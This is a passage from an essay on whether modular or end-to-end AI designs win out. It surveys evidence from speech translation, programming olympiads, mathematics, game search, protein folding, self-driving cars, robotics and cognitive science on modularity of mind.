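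Cascades beat direct systems again in 2025. *KIT's Offline Speech Translation and Instruction Following Submission for IWSLT 2025* (Koneru, Züfle and colleagues, 2025) describes a cascade for translation but an end-to-end model for a newer track, in which systems also answer questions about speech and summarise it. Zanon Boito, Yadav and colleagues (2026) tied for first place in the short version of that track with a speech LLM, a large language model that takes in audio directly. A team from Valencia stayed with a cascade for live translation, partly because cascades had done best at that task in 2025 (*MLLP-VRAIN UPV system for the IWSLT 2026 Simultaneous Speech Translation task*, 2026).

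For a broader comparison, Papi, Garcia Gilabert and colleagues (2025), in *Hearing to Translate*, tested 12 cascades, four older direct models and six speech LLMs on 16 sets of recordings. They used an automatic measure of quality on which people agree with the ranking about 90% of the time when two systems differ by two points. Some of the scores were:

| System | Design | From English | Into English | Online videos, from English |
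|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seamless | Direct | 88.6 | 88.3 | 26.6 |
| Seamless + Aya | Cascade | 93.2 | 91.1 | 36.6 |
| Whisper + Aya | Cascade | 93.2 | 92.6 | 66.2 |
| Qwen2-Audio | Speech LLM | 82.2 | 80.6 | 38.0 |
| Voxtral | Speech LLM | 94.7 | 91.8 | 65.2 |
| Qwen3-Omni | Speech LLM | 94.4 | 93.5 | 66.3 |

Overall, Papi and colleagues judged cascades the most reliable, although the best recent speech LLMs matched or beat them in several settings. The cascade's advantage in the first two rows is not clear evidence for modular design, because both systems use the same speech model but only the cascade adds Aya, a language model trained on a great deal of text. Another direct model, OWSM, scored 51.7 when it translated from English by itself and 91.8 when it only transcribed and Aya translated. Voxtral and Qwen3-Omni, which also contain strong language models, performed about as well as the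 cascades. Access to a good language model explains more of these scores than the choice between a cascade and a single system.

Modularity did make that access easy. Recordings paired with translations are scarce, but transcribed speech and translated text are plentiful, and a cascade can learn from each separately. Speech LLMs have the same advantage because developers typically build them by joining an existing speech encoder to an existing language model through an adapter, a small network that converts the encoder's output into vectors the language model can use. Zanon Boito and colleagues trained their adapter on transcribed speech alone. Even the successful "end-to-end" systems therefore rely heavily on separate training, and they differ from a cascade most clearly in passing vectors instead of text between components.

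Billa (2026), in *The Cascade Equivalence Hypothesis*, controlled for the language model by comparing three speech LLMs with cascades built on the same language models. The tasks were classification and question answering, not translation. On common-sense questions, agreement between the speech LLM Ultravox and a cascade was 0.65 when their language models differed and 0.78 when they matched, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. When both misclassified a news story, they chose the same wrong topic 96% of the time. Billa also found the words of the transcript represented inside Ultravox, and evidence that it needed them to answer. Qwen2-Audio agreed with its matched cascade less often, so not every speech LLM works like a cascade. Those that do may have inherited the division between speech recognition and language understanding from the components they were built from.

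Access to the sound should help most with emotion and sarcasm. On sarcasm, Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash scored 68.1%, compared with 60.0% for the strongest cascade, but on emotion both scored about 52%. In judging whether a sentence was positive or negative, Gemini led by two points on clean recordings but trailed by 5.6 when Billa added loud background chatter. Billa credits the cascades' robustness to noise to Whisper's training on 680,000 hours of varied audio, so data is again the likely cause.

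Other results from 2026 depend on the kind of speech and the measure used. *The Role of Disfluencies in Speech Translation* (2026) reports that cascades did much better than every system that took in audio directly on speech full of hesitations and repetitions. Direct systems did better for Nigerian languages in *NaijaS2ST* (2026) and for Tibetan in *Ti-Audio* (2026). Data is scarce for these languages, so a simple reading of Shah's threshold would favour the cascade. It probably lost because its recogniser made many mistakes, which were passed on to the translator. In *Benchmarking Speech-to-Speech Translation Models* (2026), Qwen3-Omni produced the best text when translating into English, but a cascade ranked first when the researchers scored a transcript of the spoken output. When translating out of English, the end-to-end systems sounded much more natural, with ratings of 4.32 and 3.65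 compared with 2.66 and 2.41 for the cascades.

Speech translation is thus a partial exception to premise 1. A division of labour that engineers chose decades ago remains competitive seven years after the first Translatotron. The gap has narrowed, as premise 3 predicts, but better components have improved both designs.

### Programming contests

OpenAI's *Competitive Programming with Large Reasoning Models* (2025) compares a strategy that people wrote with one that a model learned. The International Olympiad in Informatics (IOI) gives secondary-school students six difficult programming problems, each divided into subtasks. For the 2024 contest, OpenAI gave its reasoning model o1 extra training on programming and surrounded it with a designed selection procedure. The resulting system, o1-ioi, worked as follows:

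1. It treated each subtask as a separate problem and wrote 10,000 candidate programs for it.
2. The model wrote test inputs, and the system grouped programs that gave identical outputs on all of them.
3. A formula ranked the groups, using a learned score and penalties for failed tests. OpenAI had tuned the penalties on problems from earlier years.
4. The system submitted up to 50 programs per problem, the limit for human contestants, starting with the hardest subtasks.

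OpenAI's o1-ioi scored 213 of 600 points at the 2024 International Olympiad in Informatics, close to the middle of the human field. Fifty randomly chosen submissions per problem would have averaged 156, so the selection procedure added 57 points. When OpenAI allowed 10,000 submissions per problem and dropped the selection procedure, the score rose to 362, just above the gold-medal threshold of about 360. The model had already written good enough programs, but the hand-designed procedure had not selected them.

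OpenAI later gave the same problems to o3, a general reasoning model trained with more reinforcement learning. o3 received each problem whole and wrote about 1,000 programs for it, and OpenAI submitted the 50 on which o3 had spent the most computation. o3 scored 396. During training it had learned to check its work in some ways, such as writing a slow but simple program and comparing its answers with those of a faster one. These checks partly reproduce what the designers of o1-ioi had built by hand.

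The losing system had designed modules, and no joint training connected them to the model. This makes it a closer test of the dispute than ImageNet, but it is still confounded. Ratings from Codeforces, a programming contest website, separate some of the causes:

| Model | No designed selection | Full designed selection |
|---|---|---|
| o1-ioi | 1807 | 2214 |
| o3 | 2724 | Not reported |

The designed procedure added 407 points to o1-ioi's score, and 285 of those came from a simple filter that rejected programs that failed the public tests. When neither model used the procedure, o3 scored 917 points higher than o1-ioi. More training therefore added more points than the procedure did, but there is no score for o3 with the procedure, so it is unclear whether the procedure would have helped o3 too. The version of o3 that took the IOI test was also trained on more recent data.

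Researchers soon built hand-designed procedures around newer models again. Samadi, Ficek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Test-Time Compute to Achieve IOI Gold Medal with Open-Weight Models*, grouped and ranked candidate programs much as o1-ioi had, and reached gold at the 2025 IOI with a model that anyone can download. *Nemotron-Cascade 2* (2026) describes a loop of up to 50 rounds per subtask, each producing 40 candidates and using the judges' verdicts from earlier rounds. *Post-Training Language Models for Gold-Medal Performance in Coding Competitions* (2026) combines reinforcement learning with another designed loop that generates and corrects programs. These results fit Shah's picture, in which training absorbs one generation of hand-built structure while people add new structure to extend what the systems can do. They also suggest that design can partly replace scale for teams that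 lack the strongest models.

### Mathematics

In July 2024 Google DeepMind tested two specialised systems on the year's International Mathematical Olympiad. People first translated the problems into formal languages. AlphaProof searched for proofs in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. It had trained on about a million problems that a language model had translated into Lean. AlphaGeometry 2 combined a language model, which suggested extra points and lines, with a program that deduced their consequences by fixed rules. Together the systems solved four of the six problems and scored 28 of 42 points, one short of gold, though some solutions took up to three days.

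A year later Deep Think, a version of DeepMind's general language model Gemini, read the new problems and wrote its proofs in English within the contest's time limit. It solved five of the six problems and scored 35 points, enough for gold. An experimental OpenAI model got the same score.

The 2024 design had separate systems for different branches of mathematics and relied on people to translate problems at one of its interfaces, so the general model replaced designed modules as well as separate training. However, the problems were different in 2025, and the underlying language models had improved over the year. DeepMind also trained Deep Think on mathematical reasoning, let it explore several ideas in parallel, and gave it a collection of good solutions and some hints about olympiad problems. Harmonic's system Aristotle, which combined a language model's informal reasoning with proof search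 in Lean and a separate geometry solver, also solved five of the six problems in 2025. Dropping the formal machinery was evidently not necessary for the higher score, although it did remove the need for human translation.

General models have since gone far beyond olympiads. GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, where the best result in July 2025 was about 5%, according to QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026). AI has also settled well-known open problems, but checking the results is still a separate job. Nine outside mathematicians verified an OpenAI model's disproof of Paul Erdős's unit distance conjecture, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI shifts the boundary of automated reasoning* (2026). Lean's proof checker accepted the disproof of the polynomial Hirsch conjecture, a problem about high-dimensional shapes, as Sophie Huiberts wrote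 in *The poly Hirsch conjecture is solved! And strongly poly LP!* (2026).

A proof checker is a designed module with a very narrow interface. It receives a formal proof and accepts or rejects it. The rules of logic are exact, so people can specify this job exactly. No one can specify how to find a promising idea with the same exactness, and learned methods have taken over that task. Premise 2, that training finds better jobs and interfaces than people can specify, therefore looks much stronger for finding proofs than for checking them.

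### Search in games

Game-playing programs have kept a designed part for a similar reason. DeepMind's AlphaGo, which beat the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016, used separately trained networks to suggest moves and to judge positions. AlphaGo Zero combined the two jobs in one network, learned only from games against itself, and beat the earlier program 100 games to nil. The networks in the two programs did much the same jobs, so separate training is one possible cause of the earlier program's defeat.

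*Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge* (Silver et al., 2017) compares four designs trained on the same set of games. Two used an older type of layer and two used a newer type. In each pair, one design used a single network to predict both moves and the winner, and the other used a separate network for each. Combining the two jobs raised playing strength by about 600 Elo points, as did the newer layers. A 600-point lead corresponds to winning about 97% of games. The combined network also ran faster, which accounts for part of its gain. Few comparisons separate the effects of joint training and network design so well.

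AlphaGo Zero's single network still relied on search, a hand-written procedure that explores possible moves and uses the network to evaluate them. The system had a rating of 5,185 with search and 3,055 without it. Its successor, MuZero, learned its own model of each game's rules but kept the search. *Grandmaster-Level Chess Without Search* (Ruoss et al., 2024) describes a network that plays chess at grandmaster level by choosing each move directly. Its training examples came from Stockfish, a chess program that searches, so the network still depended on search for training, though not for play. It also remained weaker than Stockfish.

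### Protein structure

Both joint training and design contributed to AlphaFold, DeepMind's system for predicting the three-dimensional shape of a protein. In the 2018 version, a network predicted the distances between the protein's building blocks, and a separate procedure then found a shape that fitted them. The 2020 version used a single network, trained to predict the positions of the atoms directly. It was far more accurate, with a median score above 92 out of 100 in that year's blind test. But the network also had a new design and learned partly from its own confident predictions, so comparing the two versions alone does not show how much joint training helped.

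In *Highly Accurate Protein Structure Prediction with AlphaFold* (2021), Jumper and colleagues removed features of the 2020 system one group at a time. Accuracy fell when they stopped the error in the final shape from adjusting the earlier layers, which is direct evidence for end-to-end training. It also fell when they removed hand-designed geometric operations, which use the fact that the distances from A to B and from B to C limit the distance from A to C.

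AlphaFold 3, released in 2024, replaced the specialised component that built the protein's shape with a more general one, and extended the system to DNA and small molecules, as Sutton's argument would lead us to expect. But the new version kept the triangle operations, and it still begins with a conventional database search for related proteins, which training does not adjust in response to errors in the final structure.

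## Driving and robotics

Companies have put both modular and end-to-end driving systems on public roads, where a mistake can kill someone. Developers therefore need more than good average performance. They also have to find rare failures and convince others that few remain. For this reason, they have kept some hand-designed components even though learned components now do most of the driving.

### From a chain of modules to one network

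*The Era of End-to-End Autonomy* (Nebot and Berrio Perez, 2026) describes the classic driving system as a chain of four modules. Perception turns data from cameras, radar and lidar (which measures distance with laser pulses) into a list of objects with positions and speeds. Prediction forecasts where each object will go over the next few seconds. Planning chooses a path for the car, and control converts the path into steering, throttle and braking. Engineers can test each module separately and replace one without rebuilding the others.

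The list of objects is an interface that loses information, much as a transcript does. It may record a pedestrian's position and speed but not that she is looking at her phone. Dmitri Dolgov, co-chief executive of the driverless taxi company Waymo, told Understanding AI that no one can list a set of variables sufficient for good driving (*Waymo and Tesla's self-driving systems are more similar than people think*).

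A single network can avoid this interface by converting sensor data directly into steering commands. *End-to-End Learning vs. Modular Architectures* (Kapse, 2026) traces the idea to ALVINN, a 1989 network with 29 hidden units that followed roads using a 30-by-32-pixel camera image and a laser range finder. Instead of steering commands, modern networks often output a trajectory, which is the series of positions the car should pass through over the next few seconds. Developers usually train these networks first to copy human drivers, then use reinforcement learning to teach them to handle rare and dangerous situations.

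Other designs keep the stages but train them jointly. In UniAD, which Hu and colleagues presented in *Planning-oriented Autonomous Driving* (2023), separate components track objects, map the road, forecast motion, predict which areas other vehicles will occupy and plan a path. The components pass vectors to each other and also produce outputs people can read. Training penalises errors in each of these outputs as well as in the final path. Hu and colleagues trained the tracking and mapping components first, then everything together. UniAD therefore got the kind of intermediate feedback that, in theory, makes long chains easier to learn.

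Waymo's EMMA, from 2024, adapts Google's Gemini language model to driving. It turns camera images into trajectories, lists of objects and descriptions of the road, all written as text. Training it on the three tasks together improved its performance on each. But its estimates of positions in space were poor and it needed a lot of computation, so it remained a research prototype. Dolgov told Understanding AI that such a design is easy to start with but "wildly inadequate" for full autonomy at scale.

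### What four companies run

Each of the main developers has described its own design. Waymo did so in *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025), and Tesla's head of AI, Ashok Elluswamy, did so in a talk, *Building Foundational Models for Robotics at Tesla* (2026). Alex Kendall, who runs the British company Wayve, explained its design in Sequoia Capital's *How End-to-End Learning Created Autonomous Driving 2.0*. Mobileye, which supplies driving systems to carmakers, described its design in *Compound AI* (2025).

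| Company | Main design | What stays readable or separate |
|---|---|---|
| Waymo | Three large components, trained end to end | Lists of objects and road features, and a separate layer that checks every planned path |
| Tesla | One network from cameras to steering and acceleration | Extra outputs for finding errors, and a second chip with its own copy of the network |
| Wayve | One network from sensors to motion | A "safety expert" subsystem |
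| Mobileye | Separate models for sensing, planning and acting | Each stage, fixed safety rules and several independent kinds of sensor |

In Waymo's design, a fast component combines camera, lidar and radar data into objects and vectors. A slower vision-language model, trained with Gemini, interprets unusual scenes. For example, if a vehicle is burning ahead but the lane is clear, the model can signal that the car should turn around. A third component uses the output of both to predict what other road users will do and to propose trajectories. During training, the error passes back through all three. The large models are too slow for a car, so Waymo trains smaller ones to imitate them.

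The checking layer then checks each proposed path against physical limits and traffic laws and can block it. Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026) says this layer also uses AI, and recommends a few large models over many small modules for jobs such as detecting pedestrians or reading traffic lights. Waymo therefore now shares much of Shah's view of how to build the driver, and it disagrees with Tesla mostly about checking. Srikanth Thirumalai, a Waymo vice president, said in Axios' *Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving* (2026) that pure end-to-end systems had not met the company's safety requirements. He gave no figures, and Axios noted that strict standards would favour Waymo, which has a long head start.

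Tesla replaced thousands of lines of hand-written driving rules with a single network in 2024. To explain why rules failed, Elluswamy gives the example of a giant puddle. A car should normally stay out of the oncoming lane, but not if that lane is visibly empty and the alternative is to drive through deep water. Driving involves too many such small judgements for programmers to write them all down. Tesla's network also outputs the vehicles, traffic lights and road boundaries it detects, along with descriptions in words, which engineers use to trace a bad decision to an error in how the network interpreted the scene. The car's two chips check each other, and either can take over if the other breaks. But if both run copies of the same network, they probably make the same mistakes, so having two chips protects better against hardware failure than against bad driving decisions.

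Tesla is still replacing other parts of its software with learned behaviour. Version 15, which reached its first users in November 2026, learns from the routes other Tesla drivers take, though so far only near the start and end of a trip. Tesla says this version handles critical safety situations 25 times better, but Nedelea points out in *Tesla FSD V15 Makes Your Drive Look Like Grand Theft Auto* that the company has not said what it is comparing this with.

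Wayve's main evidence for its approach is how well its system adapts to new cities. Ontario Teachers' Pension Plan, a Wayve investor, reports that the system has driven in more than 500 cities without local tuning. Kendall accepts that more data alone will not remove dangerous errors and that the design has to be safe. Understanding AI found no details of how the safety subsystem works. In London, Wayve's taxi service with Uber begins with a licensed driver in every car, according to Futurum's *Wayve and Uber Put British AI on London's Roads*.

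Mobileye relies most on designed modules. One is Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), a set of rules that Shalev-Shwartz, Shashua and a colleague published in 2017. The rule for following another car sets the minimum gap for the worst case. Suppose both cars are travelling at 20 m/s and the rear car takes half a second to respond. During that time it accelerates at 2 m/s², covers 10.25 metres and reaches 21 m/s. It then brakes gently, at 4 m/s², and travels another 21²/(2 × 4), or about 55.1, metres before stopping. The front car brakes hard, at 8 m/s², and stops within 20²/(2 × 8), or 25, metres. The rear car must therefore keep a gap of about 65.4 − 25, or 40.4, metres.

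Like a proof checker, this calculation does a job that people can specify exactly, and training can improve it little. It still depends on perception, because the system can't apply the rule to a car in front that it hasn't detected.

Mobileye also defends its design with a distinction from statistics. Bias is error that arises because a system cannot represent the full richness of the road, and variance is error that arises because it fits its training data too closely. Fixed stages and rules add some bias in return for less variance. More data reduces variance but does nothing about the bias that the rules introduced, so the same argument implies that Mobileye's advantage should shrink as data grows. Shah's threshold predicts this too. (Mobileye abbreviates its "Compound AI System" to CAIS, which has nothing to do with Drexler's term.)

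The word "compound" covers quite different designs. Mobileye develops its layers independently, whereas *Compound AI* (Agarwal, 2026) describes a General Motors design that trains a shared network end to end, adds readable outputs and places fixed limits on the resulting paths. The General Motors design is much closer to Waymo's system than to Mobileye's.

Safety records don't show which design is better. Waymo reports that its cars have less than a tenth as many serious-injury crashes as human drivers. Elluswamy says Teslas driven by the company's software are twice as safe as Teslas driven manually. But Waymo's cars drive themselves in selected cities, with lidar and detailed maps, while most of Tesla's mileage comes from customers' cars that use cameras and have a human supervisor. These differences could easily outweigh the effect of the architecture.

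### Why open-loop scores mislead

Many published comparisons use open-loop tests, which replay a recorded drive and measure how far a system's proposed path is from the one the human driver took. In a closed-loop test, the system controls a simulated car, so its actions affect the situations it faces next.

Suppose a system steers one centimetre too far left every tenth of a second. An open-loop test returns it to the recorded driver's position each time, so the measured error is always one centimetre. If the system were driving, it could be a metre too far left after ten seconds, in a situation that seldom appears in recordings of careful human drivers.

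Averages can also hide the failures that matter most. For example, two systems might be tested on 1,000 recorded moments, ten of which require sudden braking. System A is off by 0.2 metres in routine moments and 10 metres in the braking moments, for an average error of 0.298 metres. System B is off by 0.3 metres in routine moments and 1 metre in the braking moments, for an average of 0.307 metres. System A scores better, even though it may crash in all ten braking moments.

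In 2023 Zhai and colleagues showed a weakness in a popular open-loop test of driving systems. They gave a small network little more than the car's own recent motion, with no information about other traffic. Its planned paths were still closer to the human driver's than those of UniAD and other camera-based systems. Most of the recordings showed cars driving straight ahead, so continuing as before was usually a good guess.

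Rowe, Girgis and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Self-Play for End-to-End Driving*, compared systems in HUGSIM, a realistic closed-loop simulator. They trained versions of a network called DrivoR without any human trajectories:

| System | Source of its driving skill | Driving score |
|---|---|---|
| UniAD | Human trajectories | 32.7 |
| DrivoR, proposing one path | Human trajectories | 20.7 |
| DrivoR, proposing one path | Self-play | 33.2 |
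| DrivoR, choosing among several paths | Human trajectories | 35.7 |
| DrivoR, choosing among several paths | Self-play | 38.5 |

In self-play, copies of the same system drive among each other. Switching to self-play added 12.5 points to the simpler DrivoR's score, more than the gap between UniAD and any other system in the table, so the source of experience can matter as much as the architecture. But on the most extreme scenes, the DrivoR that chose among several paths scored lower after self-play (21.6) than after learning from people (32.5).

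Rowe and colleagues also trained their end-to-end driver in stages, because reinforcement learning directly from images would have been impractical. First, a small teacher network learned to drive by reinforcement learning from exact lists of objects. A larger student network then drove using images of a simplified world made of boxes, and learned to copy what the teacher would have done in each situation the student reached. Finally, they adapted the perception half of the student to real images and left the planning half unchanged. The result is a single network that maps images to a trajectory, but its training relied on a human-chosen division between perception and planning.

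### How driving improves with scale

Several studies have measured whether driving networks keep improving with scale, as language models do. *Scaling Laws of Motion Forecasting and Planning* (2025), from Waymo, reports that closed-loop driving improves as training loss falls, and that the most efficient models are fairly small. As in other work, the loss follows a power law, so each tenfold increase in computation multiplies it by roughly the same factor. If that factor were 0.8, a thousandfold increase would roughly halve the loss. *DriveVLA-W0* (2025) reports that Naumann and colleagues found similar gains for end-to-end driving in both open- and closed-loop tests.

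Perception may benefit less from more data. *STELLAR* (2026) finds that networks for detecting objects in three dimensions improve with more data, but without the strong, regular trend common in language models. It attributes this to the repetitiveness of much driving data and to labels produced by other software, whose errors limit what the network can learn. Training on the final trajectory could avoid the problem of bad labels, which is a reason to expect joint training to help as data grows. But each of these studies examines one kind of system without comparing it with a modular one, so none tests Shah's threshold.

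### Predictions that come too late

Better driving scores do not guarantee that a network has learned to anticipate danger. *What Probing Reveals about Autonomous Driving* (Jeon, Kim and colleagues, 2026) examines three networks that receive lists of objects instead of camera images. One learned by copying recorded drives and another by reinforcement learning in a simulator. The third, called SMART, predicts the motion of many vehicles at once.

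To find out where a network predicted another car would go, the researchers divided the surrounding area into 64 squares, each 12.5 metres wide. They trained a simple classifier, called a probe, to read from the network's internal numbers which square the other car would occupy one to four seconds later. With more training data, the copying network drove better, though the gains levelled off after about 20,000 scenes, and it learned to ignore distant vehicles. But before a collision, the probe's signal for the area near the car became clear only in the final second. At 50 kilometres an hour, a car travels about 14 metres in that time, roughly its braking distance on a dry road. The network trained by reinforcement learning showed a similar pattern, though it crashed too rarely to give much data.

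Jeon and colleagues then altered the network's internal numbers for one vehicle to represent a different future position, and used a second probe to see whether the network's planned path changed. It did in 36 of 59 cases for the copying network, 37 of 58 for the one trained by reinforcement learning and 40 of 64 for SMART, or about 62% overall. In most cases, the new position put the other car in the planned path, to test whether the network would avoid it. Only 34 of the 181 cases involved correcting a mistaken prediction. The study also measured changes to the plan inside the network, not to the path that a car then drove.

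Still, the results suggest that the plans depend partly on predictions, and that end-to-end training had not made those predictions good enough where they mattered most. In another test, the researchers removed all the other vehicles, which should have made driving easier, but the cars left the road more often. The networks had apparently learned to use traffic as a cue for where to drive. Jeon and colleagues suggest adding prediction tasks to the training, as UniAD does. This would keep joint training but let people specify one of the things the network has to learn.

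### Slow planners and fast controllers

Robot designers face the same choice between one network and several. A vision-language-action model takes camera images and a written instruction and outputs movements. Google DeepMind's RT-2 (2023) did this by adapting a vision-language model to output movements as text. Training on images and text from the web helped it follow instructions about objects that weren't in its robot training data. But the largest version, with 55 billion parameters, produced one to three commands per second, which is far too slow for a robot that has to keep its balance.

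Layered designs address the problem of speed by having a large model guide a smaller, faster one. In Helix, which the robot maker Figure introduced in 2025, a model with 7 billion parameters interprets the scene seven to nine times a second and sends a vector to a network with 80 million parameters. The smaller network controls the robot's upper body 200 times a second. Figure chose each layer's job but trained the two together, so they learned what information the vector should carry. The interface in Google DeepMind's Gemini Robotics 1.5, also from 2025, is easier to read because one model reasons about the task and writes instructions in ordinary language for a vision-language-action model to carry out.

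Training such layers jointly can do harm. Driess and colleagues found in *Knowledge Insulating Vision-Language-Action Models* (2025) that attaching a new, untrained movement network to a trained vision-language model and adjusting both slowed learning and damaged what the model already knew. They got better results when they prevented the movement network's errors from changing the vision-language model and taught that model about movements through a separate objective.

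Both specialised and general systems improved quickly in 2026. Google DeepMind reported in *Gemini Robotics 2.5* (2026) that a humanoid running its models had picked and packed car parts on Mercedes-Benz production lines with 96% success. In *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (2026), the testing firm Artificial Analysis gave general-purpose language models control of a simulated humanoid. The best, GPT-6.2 Astra, succeeded in 61 of 100 attempts across ten tasks. Because the tasks differed and the second set was simulated, comparing the two success rates does not show how much specialisation helps.

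### Drexler's example of conversation and driving

In 2019 Drexler doubted that training a single system with reinforcement learning was the best way to achieve both witty conversation and skilful driving, and expected separate but linked resources instead.

Waymo's system is much like this. Its language model helps the car understand a police officer's hand signals, but Waymo says that such a model could not drive by itself, because it reacts too slowly and its sense of where things are is not good enough. Mobileye is developing a similar system, as Schwiger reports in *Mobileye Develops a “Social Intelligence” Layer for Autonomous Driving Systems* (2026). A slow layer interprets the social situation and can make the car more cautious, while a fast layer steers and brakes.

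Drexler predicted less accurately where the parts would come from. Waymo built the slow part of its driver from Gemini, a model that also holds conversations, and uses the driving error to help train it. Tesla trained the vision component of version 15 on millions of internet videos and also uses it in its humanoid robot, Optimus. Drexler was right that a driver needs experience of things beyond the road, such as children chasing balls in a playground. Developers now supply much of that experience by pretraining a general network and adapting it, which is closer to what Ngo and Barnett expected.

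The humanoid test challenges Drexler more directly, since the models that controlled the robot were built for general use, including conversation. But a 61% success rate is far from skilful driving. These models also learned much of what they know by predicting text, whereas Drexler's doubt was about reinforcement learning. A fair test would train one system to both drive and talk, and two separate systems to do one each, with the same total data and computation, then compare how well they perform each task.

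## What the evolution of the human mind shows

Most people can talk while they drive, and they learned both skills with the same brain. Ngo treated this general ability as evidence about AI, arguing that a search process produced the human mind as an integrated, agent-like whole, so a similar process should produce similar AI (premise 6). This argument works only if the human mind is in fact integrated and AI development resembles evolution in the respects that made it so.

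### Perception, language and thought

The philosopher Jerry Fodor argued in 1983 that perception and the understanding of language are modular but reasoning is not. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Modularity of Mind* (2009), he listed nine features of mental modules, including speed, automatic operation and a narrow subject matter. The most important was informational encapsulation, which means that a system can use only its input and its own stored information, whatever else the person knows. In the Müller-Lyer illusion, two lines of equal length look unequal because the arrowheads on one point inwards and those on the other point outwards. They still look unequal to someone who has just measured them, because the visual system can't use that knowledge.

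Modules also limit the information that flows out of them. A listener can report what a sentence meant, but not the steps the brain took to turn sounds into words and work out their grammar.

Fodor thought that the systems that form beliefs could not work this way, because anything a person knows might turn out to be relevant to anything else. In his example, botany could in principle constrain astronomy. How well the evidence supports a belief also depends on how that belief fits with everything else the person believes. An encapsulated system cannot draw on all of this knowledge. Ngo's example of essay-writing and Shah's example of an academic who carries an idea from one discipline to another both require this ability. Fodor concluded that science would struggle to explain such thinking at all, since it has no simple parts to study in isolation. If so, designers would also struggle to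 specify its parts, as Ngo argued.

Some experiments suggest that even perception is less encapsulated than Fodor claimed. People who see one flash accompanied by two beeps often report two flashes. In another experiment, a cough replaced the first sound of a word ending in "eel". Listeners heard "wheel" when the sentence went on to mention an axle, and "peel" when it mentioned an orange. A speech cascade can't use context this way when its recogniser works from sound alone. Other reported effects of thought on sight have held up less well. People who threw a heavy ball at a target judged it to be farther away than people who threw a light one, but the difference disappeared when researchers told them to report only how far away it looked. Human perception therefore seems to have wider interfaces than Fodor described, though they are still narrow enough that the lines in the Müller-Lyer illusion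 look unequal even to someone who has measured them and found them equal.

### Massive modularity

*Modularity in Cognition* describes how some evolutionary psychologists extended the idea of modules to reasoning, judgement and decision-making. Leda Cosmides and John Tooby argued in 1992 that human ancestors repeatedly faced separate problems, such as finding food, shelter and mates. If specialised mechanisms solve such problems faster and more reliably than general ones, natural selection should have given the mind many of them. The philosopher Peter Carruthers added that a complex biological system can evolve only if its parts can change independently.

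Both arguments have weak points. Some traits can't change independently. The number of lungs, for example, depends on the same genes and developmental processes that make the body symmetrical. Limits on how brains grow may also prevent evolution from enlarging one area without affecting others. Another critic, Richard Samuels, doubted that many specialised devices would solve problems better than a few general ones with a library of specialised programs. His alternative resembles Barnett's picture of AI, in which developers adapt one foundation model to many tasks. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy finds no compelling general argument for massive modularity and little direct evidence for it.

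The disagreement is also smaller than the name suggests. Carruthers dropped encapsulation from the definition of a module, along with most of Fodor's other features. A module in this looser sense is roughly a component that can fail without disabling the others and whose inner workings the rest of the mind can't inspect. Even on this definition, Carruthers's *Moderately Massive Modularity* describes the mind as "massively, but by no means wholly, modular".

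Fodor objected that a mind made only of specialists would need something to send each piece of information to the right one, and that this router would have to be general. Ngo raised the same objection about the orchestrator in CAIS. The psychologist Clark Barrett answered Fodor with an analogy to enzymes, which float among many molecules and bind only to those that fit. In the same way, perceptual systems could post their outputs in a shared workspace, and each specialist could pick up whatever matched its template. Drexler's proposal to match tasks with services by the similarity of their vectors works in much the same way. Both methods find a specialist for a piece of information, but neither combines what several specialists know into one plan. Carruthers suggested that language combines this knowledge, because a sentence can bring together ideas from any domain.

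### Evidence from brains

If the mind has separate parts, damage should sometimes remove one ability and spare the rest. This happens with perception and language. A brain injury can leave someone unable to recognise faces, see colour or see motion, but otherwise normal. Similar evidence for specialised reasoning is scarce. Reasoning about social exchange was once a leading candidate for a module, but people who do it poorly tend to have other social impairments too.

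Brain scans show a clear separation between language and several other mental abilities. In 2011 Evelina Fedorenko, Michael Behr and Nancy Kanwisher located each volunteer's language areas by comparing their responses to sentences with their responses to lists of made-up words. The same areas responded little or not at all to arithmetic, music, memory tasks and tasks that required controlling attention. Studies of people with brain damage also support this separation. In 2005 Rosemary Varley and colleagues described three men who had lost most of their grammar and could not reliably tell who did what to whom in a sentence. They could still do arithmetic in which the order of the numbers mattered, such as telling 59 − 13 from 13 − 59. This is some evidence against Carruthers's suggestion about language, although arithmetic does not test whether a person can combine ideas from different domains.

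Other brain areas, which the neuroscientist John Duncan named the multiple-demand network, respond to almost any difficult task. In 2013 Fedorenko, Duncan and Kanwisher found that the same small patches of the frontal and parietal lobes became active when people did arithmetic, held information in memory or ignored distractions. In a 2018 study, Alexandra Woolgar and colleagues compared the multiple-demand and language networks in 80 patients with brain damage. Damage to the multiple-demand network predicted a loss of fluid intelligence, the ability to solve unfamiliar problems, but damage to the language network did not. The reverse was true for verbal fluency.

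A common objection to dividing the brain in this way is that most areas take part in many tasks, but at least some of this apparent sharing comes from averaging scans across people. The area linked to recognising faces also responds to cars and birds, and Broca's area, once thought to be dedicated to speech, is active when people imagine movements. But many scanning studies average across people whose brains differ slightly in layout, which can make neighbouring areas look like one. When Fedorenko, Duncan and Kanwisher examined individuals in 2012, they found tissue inside Broca's area that responded selectively to language, right beside tissue belonging to the multiple-demand network.

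People who do well on vocabulary tests also tend to do well on arithmetic and on puzzles with shapes. A single general mechanism would explain this, but so would specialised mechanisms that share some parts. Suppose each of two abilities depends on ten equally important parts that vary independently from person to person. If the abilities share four of those parts, their correlation will be 4/10, or 0.4, even without a general mechanism. The scores are therefore better evidence for shared faculties (premise 5) than for a mind without modules.

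The mind has fairly separate systems for perception and language, plus a network that supports nearly every type of demanding work. These findings don't fit the description of the mind as an integrated whole. Drexler can cite the separate systems as evidence, and Ngo the general network. No one specified what these systems should do, so the brain is not a precedent for designed modules, but it does undermine the idea that an agent has to be integrated throughout. Ngo later listed coherence as one ingredient of goal-directedness and noted that people often lack it because their impulses conflict with their considered goals.

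### Why evolution produces modules

Modules are common elsewhere in biology. The forum post *Evolution of Modularity* cites protein parts that still work when joined to other proteins, and genes that, when altered, make a fly grow legs in place of antennae. Programs that imitate evolution usually produce tangled designs instead. These programs start with random candidates, score them, copy the best with small changes and repeat the process for thousands of generations. Biologists have used this contrast between natural and simulated evolution to find out which conditions lead to modules.

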